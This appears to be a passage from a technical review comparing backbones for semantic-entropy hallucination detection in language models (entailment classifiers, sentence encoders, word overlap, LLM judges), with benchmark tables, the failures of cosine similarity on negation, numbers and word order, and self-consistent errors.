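They combined this with the eigenvalue score to adjust the entropy. For Gemma-2-9B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the adjustment cut the mean squared error from 1.64 to 0.78, measured against semantic entropy computed from 100 responses. Splitting paraphrases raises the entropy, so the strictness that Grewal and colleagues criticise may partly offset the underestimate that comes from missing rare meanings.

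### Replacing the classifier inside semantic entropy

Raveendran and colleagues kept the entropy formula but changed how responses are grouped. They encoded each response together with its question, using supervised SimCSE built on RoBERTa-large, then clustered the embeddings with K-medoids. They tested four language models with about 7 billion parameters each: Falcon-7B-Instruct, two versions of Llama 2, and Gemma. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models.

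| Dataset | Semantic entropy with DeBERTa | Semantic entropy with SimCSE |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.736 | 0.745 |
| NQ Open | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| BioASQ | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.827 | 0.820 |

SimCSE did better in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, but its average lead was only 0.005. Its largest lead was 0.023, for Gemma on SQuAD. The standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.04, so no single result is convincing, although doing better in 16 of 20 does suggest a small advantage. In AUARC, SimCSE did better in 13 combinations, did worse in five and tied in two.

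Three of the four AUROC losses were on SVAMP, where the answers are numbers. An encoder may place 12 and 13 close together because they are the same kind of answer, while a classifier can treat them as contradictory. The losses are no larger than the gains elsewhere, so this explanation is tentative.

Tuning could account for much of the lead. For every combination of model and dataset, Raveendran and colleagues tried 450 pairs of settings and kept the pair with the best AUROC in cross-validation, while semantic entropy with DeBERTa had no such tuning. Choosing settings this way requires questions with known answers, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of test questions.

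The chosen settings also differed between language models, even with the same encoder. The best limit on the distance between a group's members and its medoid averaged 0.11 for Falcon and 0.23 for the chat version of Llama 2 (cosines of about 0.994 and 0.974). A cutoff that works for one language model's responses may therefore be wrong for another's.

Sankalpana and colleagues made a more direct comparison by replacing the classifier in Kernel Language Entropy with the encoder bge-large-en-v1.5 and leaving the later steps unchanged. They used six language models and 400 questions from each of five datasets. The encoder version had the highest average AUROC (0.793) and AUARC (0.553) of all the methods they compared. However, its AUROC was higher than that of ordinary semantic entropy about as often as it was lower.

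The best bandwidth was consistently 0.1, the smallest value tested. At that setting, a pair with a cosine of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.37, and a pair with a cosine of 0.97 gets only 0.05. The method therefore worked best when only near-identical embeddings counted as similar. This weakens the argument that encoders help by giving partial credit for partial similarity, since a very narrow bandwidth behaves much like strict grouping.

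### What happens when only the backbone changes?

Nguyen and colleagues ran one of the few tests that vary the similarity measure while keeping the formula fixed. They applied their pairwise score to summaries and translations by Phi-3-mini, using three similarity measures: Rouge-L, a DeBERTa entailment classifier, and a 7-billion-parameter encoder based on Qwen2 that had ranked first on the MTEB leaderboard.

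The two measures of output quality were Rouge-L and BERTScore, which matches the token vectors of two texts. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting outputs at random and 1 for always rejecting the worst ones first.

| Task and measure of quality | Encoder | Entailment | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Rouge-L | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Translation, BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
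| Summarisation, Rouge-L | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Summarisation, BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Word overlap did at least as well as the encoder in every row, and clearly better on summaries. Using Rouge-L to measure quality favors word overlap, but word overlap also led on summaries when BERTScore measured quality. BERTScore tends to reward shared words too, so human ratings would be a fairer test. Still, the result makes sense for these tasks. Summaries of one document draw on the same source, so different wording often means different content.

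The same group measured similarity with Rouge-L, a word-overlap metric, in its question-answering experiments, so those results are not evidence for encoders. Its score had an average AUROC of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 for Phi-3-mini over five datasets, compared with 0.79 and 0.80 for semantic entropy. The group also used word overlap with the reference to decide whether an answer was correct.

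Even a plain average of word overlap did nearly as well as semantic entropy, scoring within 0.02 of it for five of the six language models Nguyen and colleagues tested. For the sixth, Phi-3-mini, the plain average scored 0.75, which was 0.05 lower than semantic entropy. Their formula scored 0.834 for that model at a scale factor of 100, where it should rank questions almost exactly as the plain average does. The difference in formula is too small to account for this gap, so they may have computed the overlap differently for the two methods.

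McCabe and colleagues later included the word-overlap version of Nguyen and colleagues' score in a comparison of 11 uncertainty methods. They asked five language models to answer in one complete sentence and had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers. They ranked the methods by how often each had a higher AUROC than the others, allowing for sampling error. The word-overlap score came sixth. Semantic entropy came somewhere between seventh and eleventh, while the eigenvalue score and Kernel Language Entropy were in the top three.

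Like semantic entropy, the eigenvalue score and Kernel Language Entropy used an entailment classifier here, but they don't sort the responses into groups. Part of the problem that Grewal and colleagues attribute to the classifier may therefore come from turning its output into a yes or no. Someone worried about strictness could keep the classifier and change the formula. But the benefit may depend on answer length. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, where answers averaged four or five words, the eigenvalue score did no better than semantic entropy.

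McCabe and colleagues' ranking included no sentence encoder. The comparison described earlier, on questions about images, kept Nguyen and colleagues' formula fixed and changed only the model used with it. DeBERTa, the entailment classifier, did better than MiniLM, the sentence encoder, by about 0.09 for both language models.

### Do the groups match human judgment?

AUROC tests grouping only indirectly, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. McCabe and colleagues also compared groupings with human judgment. They gave GPT-4-turbo the example "Name a continent on Earth" and had it write questions with several correct answers. They kept 131 after removing duplicates and unsuitable questions. They then sampled 100 responses to each question from GPT-4o-mini, and one person sorted the responses by meaning.

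They then grouped the responses in three ways, using a DeBERTa entailment classifier, GPT-4o-mini as a judge of entailment, and the encoder bge-base-en-v1.5. For the encoder, they used a clustering method called DBSCAN, which links responses whose cosine similarity is above a cutoff and puts each chain of linked responses in one group. The table covers questions for which the person found more than one meaning.

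| Method | Pairwise agreement | Mutual information | Fowlkes–Mallows index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Encoder, cosine cutoff 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Encoder, cosine cutoff 0.925 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Encoder, cosine cutoff 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Encoder, cosine cutoff 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
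| Encoder, cutoff set automatically | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of response pairs on which the method and the person agree about whether the two belong together. Mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Fowlkes–Mallows index measures the overlap between the pairs that the method joins and the pairs the person joins, and is 1 when they are the same.

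With a good cutoff, the encoder does about as well as the classifier and the judge. But lowering the cutoff from 0.95 to 0.85 ruins the mutual information, and a version of the clustering method that adapts to the data also does badly. Finding a good cutoff required human labels, which the other two methods didn't need.

The best cutoffs are also strict. Two of Grewal and colleagues' three pairs, with cosines of 0.893 and 0.927, would fall below a cutoff of 0.95. Their cosines come from another encoder, so they aren't directly comparable, but a cutoff strict enough to separate different answers may also separate some paraphrases.

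McCabe and colleagues object to encoders on principle because similarity is only a proxy for equivalence. For example, the names of two continents are similar in meaning but are different answers to a question. The group's own results show that similarity can still work as a proxy when most paraphrases are closer together than most pairs of different answers. A user would have to check whether that holds for a new set of questions.

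### Language models as judges

A language model can replace the entailment classifier by answering a prompt about each pair of responses. McCabe and colleagues give the model the question and two possible answers, and ask whether one entails the other. Because the prompt includes the question, the model can identify which part of each response matters. An encoder that receives the question with each response also has some context, but it has to compress the result into an embedding before the comparison.

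In the human-label test, GPT-4o-mini did better than the classifier on mutual information and scored within 0.01 of it on the other two measures. McCabe and colleagues used the classifier for their main experiments because it was cheaper and nearly as good. GPT-4o-mini was small even for a 2024 model, so a current model might agree with people more closely, but confirming this would require running the same test.

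Another method, P(True), is to ask the language model whether its own answer is true instead of comparing responses. The uncertainty is the probability that it replies "False". With the older models that Raveendran and colleagues tested, P(True) had a lower AUROC than their encoder method in all 20 combinations, and its AUROC fell to 0.404 for Falcon on SQuAD, which is worse than guessing.

Phillips and colleagues had better results with P(True) on newer models. On the MedicalQA dataset, P(True) had an average AUROC of 68.7 across four language models, compared with 67.8 for semantic entropy and 65.6 for their own embedding method. How well models judge their own answers evidently varies a great deal by model and subject.

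### Longer and more specialised answers

Phillips and colleagues' experiments are useful because they cover more than trivia. They compared their volume score, which uses a sentence encoder, with semantic entropy for GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models, on a scale from 0 to 100. Semantic Volume, the related method from Li and colleagues, also uses embeddings.

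| Dataset | Geometric Volume | Semantic Volume | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.7 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| ScienceQA | 72.8 | 61.0 | 67.6 |
| MedicalQA | 65.6 | 61.6 | 67.8 |
| K-QA (real medical scenarios) | 69.5 | 66.3 | 64.8 |
| CLAMBER (ambiguous questions) | 59.2 | 54.1 | 52.3 |

Geometric Volume beat semantic entropy in 13 of 20 combinations. Four of the 20 used CLAMBER, where the task is to detect ambiguous questions rather than wrong answers. In the other 16, Geometric Volume did better in ten and worse in six.

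Geometric Volume's lead on K-QA comes mostly from GPT-4o mini, for which it scored 67.7 and semantic entropy scored 50.5, about the same as guessing. For the other three models, its average lead was about half a point. On MedicalQA, semantic entropy was better for three of the four models. These results don't establish that encoders are generally better for medical answers or for longer ones.

The two embedding methods differ by almost 12 points on ScienceQA, more than either differs from semantic entropy. As in McCabe and colleagues' ranking, the formula can matter more than the backbone.

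Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that one embedding may not capture everything in a long answer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that length is also a problem for semantic entropy, though they studied only single sentences. For longer texts, they suggest scoring each sentence separately and combining the scores. They also warn that mathematical expressions and code need a similarity measure designed for them.

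### Learning from the embeddings

For language models that accept images, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* instead treats the cosines as imperfect measurements and trains a classifier to interpret them.

The method samples 20 responses, encodes them with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and computes the eigenvalues of the matrix of their pairwise cosine similarities. With an ideal encoder, which gives pairs of equivalent responses a cosine of 1 and all other pairs 0, the nonzero eigenvalues are the sizes of the groups of equivalent responses.

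In a small experiment, a language model wrote ten paraphrases of the reference answer and five of a different answer for each of 100 questions. An ideal encoder would give eigenvalues of 10 and 5. MiniLM gave 8.41 and 3.96 on average, with the remaining 2.63 spread over eigenvalues that should have been zero. The language model's own internal vectors did worse, at 11.73 and 1.85, because they made the two answers look too similar.

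A Gaussian process classifier, trained on labelled questions, takes the sorted eigenvalues as input and gives questions with similar eigenvalues similar probabilities of a right answer. Its average AUROC was 0.025 to 0.145 higher than that of semantic entropy on each of the six image datasets. On TriviaQA, with Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 0.870, compared with 0.821 for semantic entropy and 0.860 for a version of Kernel Language Entropy that uses an entailment classifier.

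These gains come from labels as well as embeddings. The paper doesn't include the same classifier trained on entailment scores, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Replacing MiniLM with either of two other encoders, one of them much larger, changed AUROC by at most 0.004 on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photos. This suggests the choice of encoder isn't the main source of the improvement.

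The number of labels matters more. For one model on VizWiz, the method's AUROC rose from 0.773 with 100 labelled questions to 0.800 with 200 and 0.828 with the full training set. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 without any labels, so the method needed between 100 and 200 labels to outperform it.

The trained classifier can lose its advantage on other data. It scored 0.818 on TriviaQA, just below semantic entropy, after training on another model's answers to questions about images, and 0.616 after training on simple image classification. It often transferred well between language models on the same dataset, but two of the transfers on a set of radiology questions fell to about 0.52, close to guessing.

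On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained classifier ranked questions well, but its probability estimates, such as "80% likely to be right", were unreliable. It had the best AUROC, 0.908, but its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a method's confidence and its actual accuracy, was 0.42, compared with 0.13 for semantic entropy.

### Choosing a backbone and paying for it

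The table compares the work needed for ten responses to one question. Grouping takes more passes when there are more groups. It takes 18 passes if all ten responses agree (nine comparisons, each run in both directions) and 90 if all ten differ.

| Backbone | Computation for ten responses | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 45 simple comparisons | Nothing |
| Sentence encoder | 10 short passes | A suitable cutoff or scale for many formulas |
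| Entailment classifier, grouping | 18 to 90 passes | Nothing |
| Entailment classifier, all pairs | 90 passes | Nothing |
| Language model as judge, grouping | 18 to 90 prompts | A capable model and a budget for it |
| Encoder with a trained classifier | 10 short passes | A few hundred labelled questions |

An encoder saves little time in practice. The Gaussian process paper measured how long each method took after sampling on two image datasets. Its method took 0.66 and 1.01 seconds per question, while semantic entropy took 0.72 and 1.04. Kernel Language Entropy, which compares every pair, took 2.01 and 2.61. A language model as judge needs much more compute, because each comparison is another prompt to a large model.

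Sampling the responses usually takes more compute than comparing them, so Grewal and colleagues also fine-tune a language model to estimate the spread of its answers in embedding space in a single pass. Avoiding the extra responses saves far more compute than changing the backbone can.

For names and other answers of a few words, an encoder and an entailment classifier are both reasonable. Word overlap takes little compute and is a baseline that any more complicated method should beat. The question should go in front of each response. For numbers, comparing the values directly is safer than any of these methods.

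An entailment classifier is the better default for one-sentence answers without labelled questions, preferably with a formula that doesn't force responses into groups. With labelled questions, an encoder can match it, and a classifier trained on the encoder's embeddings may do better still if future questions resemble the labelled ones. Word overlap is the best-supported measure for summaries and is hard to beat for translations.

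None of these studies gives a strong reason to prefer one backbone over another for answers of several paragraphs. A language model that compares the answers claim by claim can look for the fact on which they differ, and its cost is easiest to justify where a mistake could do serious harm, as in medicine.

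## Which differences in meaning does a high cosine similarity hide?

Changing one name, number or "not" in an answer often moves its embedding less than rewording the whole answer does, so a contradiction can be closer to the original than a paraphrase would be. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) gives the example of a physics abstract about charged particles moving near a magnesium surface. One copy replaces "magnesium" with "beryllium" and is otherwise identical, while a faithful rewrite keeps "magnesium" but uses many more words.

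Adeola had a language model write a copy with altered meaning and a faithful rewrite for each of 83,263 texts, then tested a small 2026 encoder, F2LLM-v2-80M, on 8,327 of those texts. The average cosine with the originals was 0.9919 for the altered copies and 0.8269 for the faithful rewrites. The encoder gave the faithful rewrite the higher cosine in only 0.42% of cases.

This test is severe because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116, while a language model's responses to one question usually differ less in length. Errors of this kind also occur in milder tests, but how often depends on what changes between the texts.

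### Why one changed word matters so little

An answer with one wrong detail shares its topic and nearly all its words with the right answer. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured word overlap for short instructions. Reversed instructions had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with only 0.06 for faithful restatements. People can reverse a statement by adding or swapping a word or two, but they replace most of its words when they restate it.

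Training seldom teaches a model to separate sentences that share a topic but differ in meaning, because most in-batch negatives are about other topics. Benchmarks don't reveal the problem either, since SimCSE still did fairly well on STS after it was trained to give contradictory sentences similar embeddings.

Cosine similarity does reflect reversals of meaning, but differences in wording can outweigh them. Frias also built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original. On these pairs, the two best encoders gave a random paraphrase a higher cosine than a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. When the paraphrases shared few words with the original and the reversals shared many, every reversal had a higher cosine than every paraphrase in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task. The test had only ten pairs of each type per task, so the percentages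 are rough.

### Negation, opposites and numbers

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compared several sentences with "Global warming is real", using all-mpnet-base-v2. "Global warming is a hoax" had a cosine of 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real". The paper also included a search test in which two queries differ by a negation and each matches a different document. The encoder ranked the documents correctly for both queries in 8.1% of cases, while guessing would give 25%. An encoder that mostly ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both queries, so it does worse than chance.

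A high cosine similarity can hide a negation, including when the texts compared are answers from language models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) used the encoder GTE-large to compare a reference answer with a model's answer and with a negated copy of the reference. The reference was almost as close to its negation as to the model's answer. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about polar bears and obesity with a close paraphrase and with a negated copy, and most general-purpose encoders did not score the paraphrase as clearly more similar.

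*ALEE* tests whether an encoder scores a sentence in another language as more similar to its English translation than to an altered version of that translation. Encoders detected an added "not" more reliably than an antonym, a broader term (such as "bird" for "penguin") or a swap of who did what to whom. LaBSE scored the correct translation higher 87.9% of the time and the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so 80.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. LaBSE may have done better partly because it was trained to match translations.

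Frias found a similar order in a check from a working software system. The check raises an alarm if the cosine between a rewritten instruction and the original falls below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest pain, and its cosine was 0.9608. Negations scored about as high as faithful rewrites, and rewrites that changed a quantity or weakened "must" to "should" usually scored higher.

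Encoders compare numbers poorly because they respond to how the digits look. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 encoders on phrases such as "5 meters". Both all-mpnet-base-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B placed 2.5 meters closer to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters. On average, the encoders gave the closer of two measurements the higher similarity 68% of the time, and the best encoder reached 75%. Training a linear model to reweight the embedding dimensions raised average accuracy on held-out pairs only from 66.9% to 68.4%, so a badly scaled cosine is not the main problem.

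In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested encoders with financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" The encoder had to place the question closer to "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" than to the same sentence with 5%. Thirteen encoders averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, and BERT-style encoders averaged 51%. For four-digit whole numbers, the average across all thirteen was 50.0%.

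This task is harder than comparing two responses because it requires knowing that 20, unlike 5, is over 15, so an encoder could fail it and still embed the two stakes some distance apart. But together the two studies give little reason to trust cosine similarity when the answer is a quantity or a year.

### Replaced words, swapped words and CLIP

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP and sentence encoders on the same image captions, without the images. Each item has two captions with the same meaning and a third that reuses the words of one of them but means something else. For example, "The dog is chasing a cat" matches "The cat is being chased by a dog" but not "The cat is chasing a dog". An encoder succeeds if it places the two equivalent captions closer to each other than either is to the third, so guessing succeeds about 33% of the time.

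| Encoder | Object replaced | Relation replaced | Objects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.7 | 38.6 | 19.7 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 95.2 | 70.4 | 18.8 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 17.1 |
| all-roberta-large-v1 | 94.6 | 75.0 | 42.0 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 96.7 | 80.5 | 33.5 |

People answered 96.7% of the swapped-object items correctly. No encoder came close, and three did worse than guessing. The encoders did much better on replaced objects. In a short sentence, an encoder can often tell a new object from a new wording. This is encouraging for questions whose answers are names, because the cities in the London and Birmingham answers are a similar kind of replacement, though rare names may be harder than the everyday objects in captions.

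CLIP does worst when the relation changes, and it also fails when objects are swapped. Chen and colleagues connect its poor grammar score to earlier evidence that models trained to match images and text ignore word order.

CLIP also has trouble with "not". In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP could choose the right caption for a photo from four options. On one set of photos, it was right 82% of the time when the correct caption named an object in the photo, but only 3% of the time when the caption said that something was absent. CLIP and similar models often chose a caption that named an object in the photo, even if the caption said the object was absent. Larger versions did no better.

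Those tests compare captions with images, whereas *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) looked at the text embeddings of models of this type. It found that adding "not" moves an embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. If both embeddings have length 1, a shift of 0.31 leaves a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. So the embedding records the negation, but the cosine hardly falls. One likely cause is that negation is rare in the training data. It appears in at most 0.7% of the captions, according to a figure cited in *Not Just What's There* (2026).

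### Training that reduces the errors

The most direct remedy is to train the model with near-copies that differ in meaning as hard negatives. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 negate about 31,000 sentences in several ways, then trained all-mpnet-base-v2 to embed the negated versions farther from the originals. The cosine for the hoax sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the cosine for the "no doubt" sentence rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Adeola trained F2LLM-v2-80M in a similar way, with the faithful rewrites as positives and the altered copies as hard negatives.

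*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) presents CLIC, a method that combines pairs of photos and makes hard negatives by swapping words between their captions. The paper compares CLIC with NegCLIP, an earlier method that also swaps words. *HANCLIP* (2026) trains CLIP on negated captions.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
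| Truong and colleagues | Average of four negation benchmarks | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Adeola | Faithful rewrite ranked above altered copy (%) | 0.4 | 29.4 |
| NegCLIP | Captions with swapped words, text only (%) | 25.9 | 44.8 |
| CLIC, trained on COCO photos | Captions with swapped words, text only (%) | 25.9 | 47.2 |
| *HANCLIP* | Search with negated captions, out of 600 | 326.4 | 362.2 |

The gains are large, but none of these encoders is reliable. Adeola's encoder still scores the false copy higher in about 70% of cases. The two CLIP methods that improved most on swapped words used training photos from COCO, which is also the source of the test captions. CLIC versions trained on other photos scored between 23.1 and 30.0, close to ordinary CLIP.

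Better handling of negation can also make an encoder worse at other tasks. Truong and colleagues' encoder fell from 80.3 to 77.5 on STS and from 43.1 to 35.8 on search. Their training also teaches the encoder to place a hedged sentence, such as "I will probably go to school", close to the unhedged version. That would suit someone who cares only which answer a model gives, but not someone who wants to distinguish "the drug causes" from "the drug may cause".

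The training that best fits this use is Hoche and colleagues', because its negatives were wrong responses to the same question.

### Adding the question to each answer

Several recent methods add the question to the start of every response before encoding it. Raveendran and colleagues explain that "London" alone is ambiguous, since it could be a birthplace, a capital or a surname, and the question shows which is meant. Adding the question should also bring short and full answers closer together. If it mentions the largest city in the UK, for example, the text encoded for "London" will mention that too, just as a full-sentence answer does.

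The disadvantage is that all the texts now share a large part. As an idealised case, suppose each embedding is the sum of a question part and an answer part at right angles to each other. If the question part makes up 0.7 of the squared length and the answer part 0.3, then

cos(with question) = 0.7 + 0.3 × cos(answers alone)

The cosine between two answers rises from 0.2 to 0.76, and the cosine between two paraphrases rises from 0.9 to 0.97, so the difference between the two cosines shrinks from 0.70 to 0.21.

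For a single question, this changes only the scale. It becomes a problem when we compare questions, because a longer question takes up a larger share of the embedding. With a share of 0.9, answers with a similarity of 0.2 would score 0.92 instead of 0.76. A model whose answers vary equally for a short and a long question would therefore appear more certain about the long one.

In this idealised case, subtracting the question part would restore the original cosines. A real encoder mixes the two parts, so subtraction would restore them only approximately. The question is added because this mixing lets the encoder represent "London" differently in different contexts.

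Preparing the text for comparison can also remove differences in meaning. Sankalpana and colleagues convert each response to lower case and remove its punctuation, then add the question. If the punctuation removed includes decimal points and minus signs, 3.5 becomes 35 and −5 becomes 5, so numerical answers would need separate treatment.

### Long responses

One false detail lowers cosine similarity less in a longer response. Suppose two responses each make ten statements, nine of them identical, and the embedding weights all ten equally. If the parts of the embeddings that represent the tenth statement have a cosine of 0.2, the full embeddings have a cosine of 0.92. Real encoders don't weight statements equally, but *ALEE* found the same tendency. An altered sentence was harder to detect in a paragraph than on its own, and average accuracy fell by 15.4% on one dataset and 16.0% on another.

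Mean pooling may contribute to this problem, because it averages a changed token's vector with all the others, but changing the pooling method is not enough to fix it. F2LLM-v2-80M uses only the last token's vector, and it still gave the altered copy the higher similarity score almost every time.

Truncation hides any difference that comes after the encoder's token limit. CLIP's text encoder accepts about 77 tokens, so two responses that are identical up to that point have a cosine of exactly 1, even if they reach different conclusions later. *HANCLIP* mentions CLIP variants that accept 248 tokens, which is enough for a paragraph but not for a long chain of reasoning. Truncation can matter at higher limits too. About 17% of Adeola's faithful rewrites exceeded the 1,024-token limit of the encoder used. After training, that encoder ranked these rewrites above the false copy in 22.9% of cases,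 compared with 30.2% for rewrites that fit.

A user can avoid much of this by asking the language model to state its final answer in one sentence and encoding only that sentence. This works if the question has a single answer, but not if the response is an explanation with many claims.

### Equivalent answers that look different

Cosine similarity can also make the opposite error, giving a low score to answers that agree but differ in style or length. In Adeola's test, the original encoder gave a faithful rewrite a lower cosine than the false copy. The average gap was 0.12 when the rewrite was less than 3.6 times as long as the original text, and 0.22 when it was at least 6.7 times as long. Entailment classifiers have a similar problem, since they can separate answers that differ only in detail.

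Numbers cause this error as well. Opitz and Michail found that Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B gives "nine liters" a low similarity to every quantity written in digits, including "9 liters". The encoders also often fail to recognise equal quantities in different units, such as 1 meter and 100 centimeters. Suppose a language model answers one question with the same distance in meters and then in centimeters, and another question with two different distances in meters. The similarity scores could easily make the model appear more uncertain about the first question.

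Training can make an encoder less sensitive to style, but the encoder may also lose other distinctions. After Adeola's training, the average cosine between versions of a text in different styles rose from 0.79 to 0.96, but the encoder's precision at finding all the versions of a text in a large collection fell from 98.8% to 88.4%.

The training also taught the encoder to give lower similarity scores when details are missing. "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" and "A person is reaching up" count as different because the second omits the shirt. When comparing answers, an omission matters only if the question asks for the missing detail. "London" and a paragraph that names London should match, so complete agreement on facts is the wrong criterion for this comparison.

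### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

The contrastive loss doesn't determine which cosine means "the same answer", so further training of the same encoder can change the right threshold. Before Adeola's training, sentence pairs in which one sentence entails the other had an average cosine of 0.52, and contradictory pairs had 0.30. Afterwards the averages were 0.89 and 0.80, so a threshold of 0.75 went from above both averages to below both.

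The best threshold also depends on the texts. In Frias's tests, with the same encoder and task, it differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs that shared many words and pairs that shared few. Frias also tried five thresholds between 0.30 and 0.95, taken from existing software and vendors' advice. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs, was never above 0.70, and its median was 0.525. Guessing would give 0.5. One component of LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models, accepts an answer as correct if its cosine similarity with the reference is at least 0.8. On Frias's pairs, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

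Language adds a further difficulty. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of detecting false answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Its version of semantic entropy encodes each response with LaBSE and groups responses whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.75. The paper describes a single threshold for all the languages, chosen after an internal evaluation by native speakers.

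The language models' accuracy fell sharply in languages with less training data, but detection performance often fell several times less than that. This result covers three detection methods, two of which don't use LaBSE, so it doesn't confirm that 0.75 suits every language.

In *ALEE*, LaBSE ranked the right translation highest 91.7% of the time on average across 61 languages and varieties, but only 77% to 82% of the time for the six written varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers. Accuracy was also higher for languages with more text available for training. This evidence is indirect, because Bengali and Urdu have far more text than Romansh and *ALEE* tests rankings rather than thresholds, but it suggests setting the threshold separately for each language.

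Changing the input can make a threshold useless. In the idealised example, adding the question to each response would raise the similarity between unrelated answers from 0.2 to 0.76, so a threshold of 0.75 would group them together.

### How to check an encoder on your own questions

A user can test an encoder with labelled pairs of answers from their own field. Frias recommends varying meaning and wording separately, which takes four companions for each answer. For "London is the largest city in the UK", they could be:

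| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | London is the biggest city in the UK | No British city has more people than London |
| Different answer | Birmingham is the largest city in the UK | No British city has more people than Birmingham |

The user should encode these exactly as the real system does, with the same question text, instructions and length limit. Comparing the two rows within a column shows whether the encoder detects a changed answer when the amount of rewording is equal. The harder test compares the paraphrase in different words with the false near-copy. If the false near-copy usually scores higher, no threshold will separate such pairs. Reporting results for names, numbers, dates and negations separately will show where the errors are.

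About 100 pairs of each kind give a usable estimate. If the encoder is right 80% of the time, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 pairs and 13 with 10.

Invented pairs can show which errors are possible but not how common they are. To measure how often they occur, the user needs to sample real responses from the language model and label pairs of them as equivalent or different. The user can then choose a threshold on some of the questions and measure its accuracy on the rest, preferably including questions that someone else wrote. Frias tried to fix the software check by also using word overlap. With its settings fixed in advance, the revised check had a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on the project's own test texts but only 0.533 on texts written separately.

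Any replacement for the encoder needs the same test. The AUROC of an entailment classifier that Frias tried also fell, from 0.831 to 0.533 on the separate texts. A language model used as a judge may do better. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors of false answers on HaluEval, a collection of plausible fabrications. Embedding methods flagged about 78% of correct answers as false, even when tuned to catch only two thirds of the false ones, while GPT-4 as a judge flagged 7%.

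## When does disagreement between answers fail to measure uncertainty?

Even an encoder that always recognised whether two responses give the same answer would measure only how much the responses vary. That variation reveals errors if a language model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones and the sampled responses show this difference. Researchers test whether variation reveals errors by marking answers right or wrong, but the results can mislead if the marking has the same flaws as the uncertainty score.

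### Errors that don't vary

If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten samples, semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if the model had named Canberra every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that entropy represents uncertainty accurately only if the training data match the real world and the model reproduces their distribution without bias. Ranking answers requires only that wrong answers vary more than right ones, but a misconception common in the training data could violate even that condition.

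*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted self-consistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered once by always picking the most likely token, then 15 more times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent if all 16 responses had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between responses, but their number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of their mistakes.

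The table shows how well semantic entropy separated each type of error from right answers, measured by AUROC. SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Language model | SciQ, repeated errors | SciQ, varying errors | TriviaQA, repeated errors | TriviaQA, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
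| Mistral 12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The low scores for repeated errors follow almost entirely from the definition of entropy. When all the samples agree on a wrong answer, entropy is at its minimum, so no right answer can rank as more certain.

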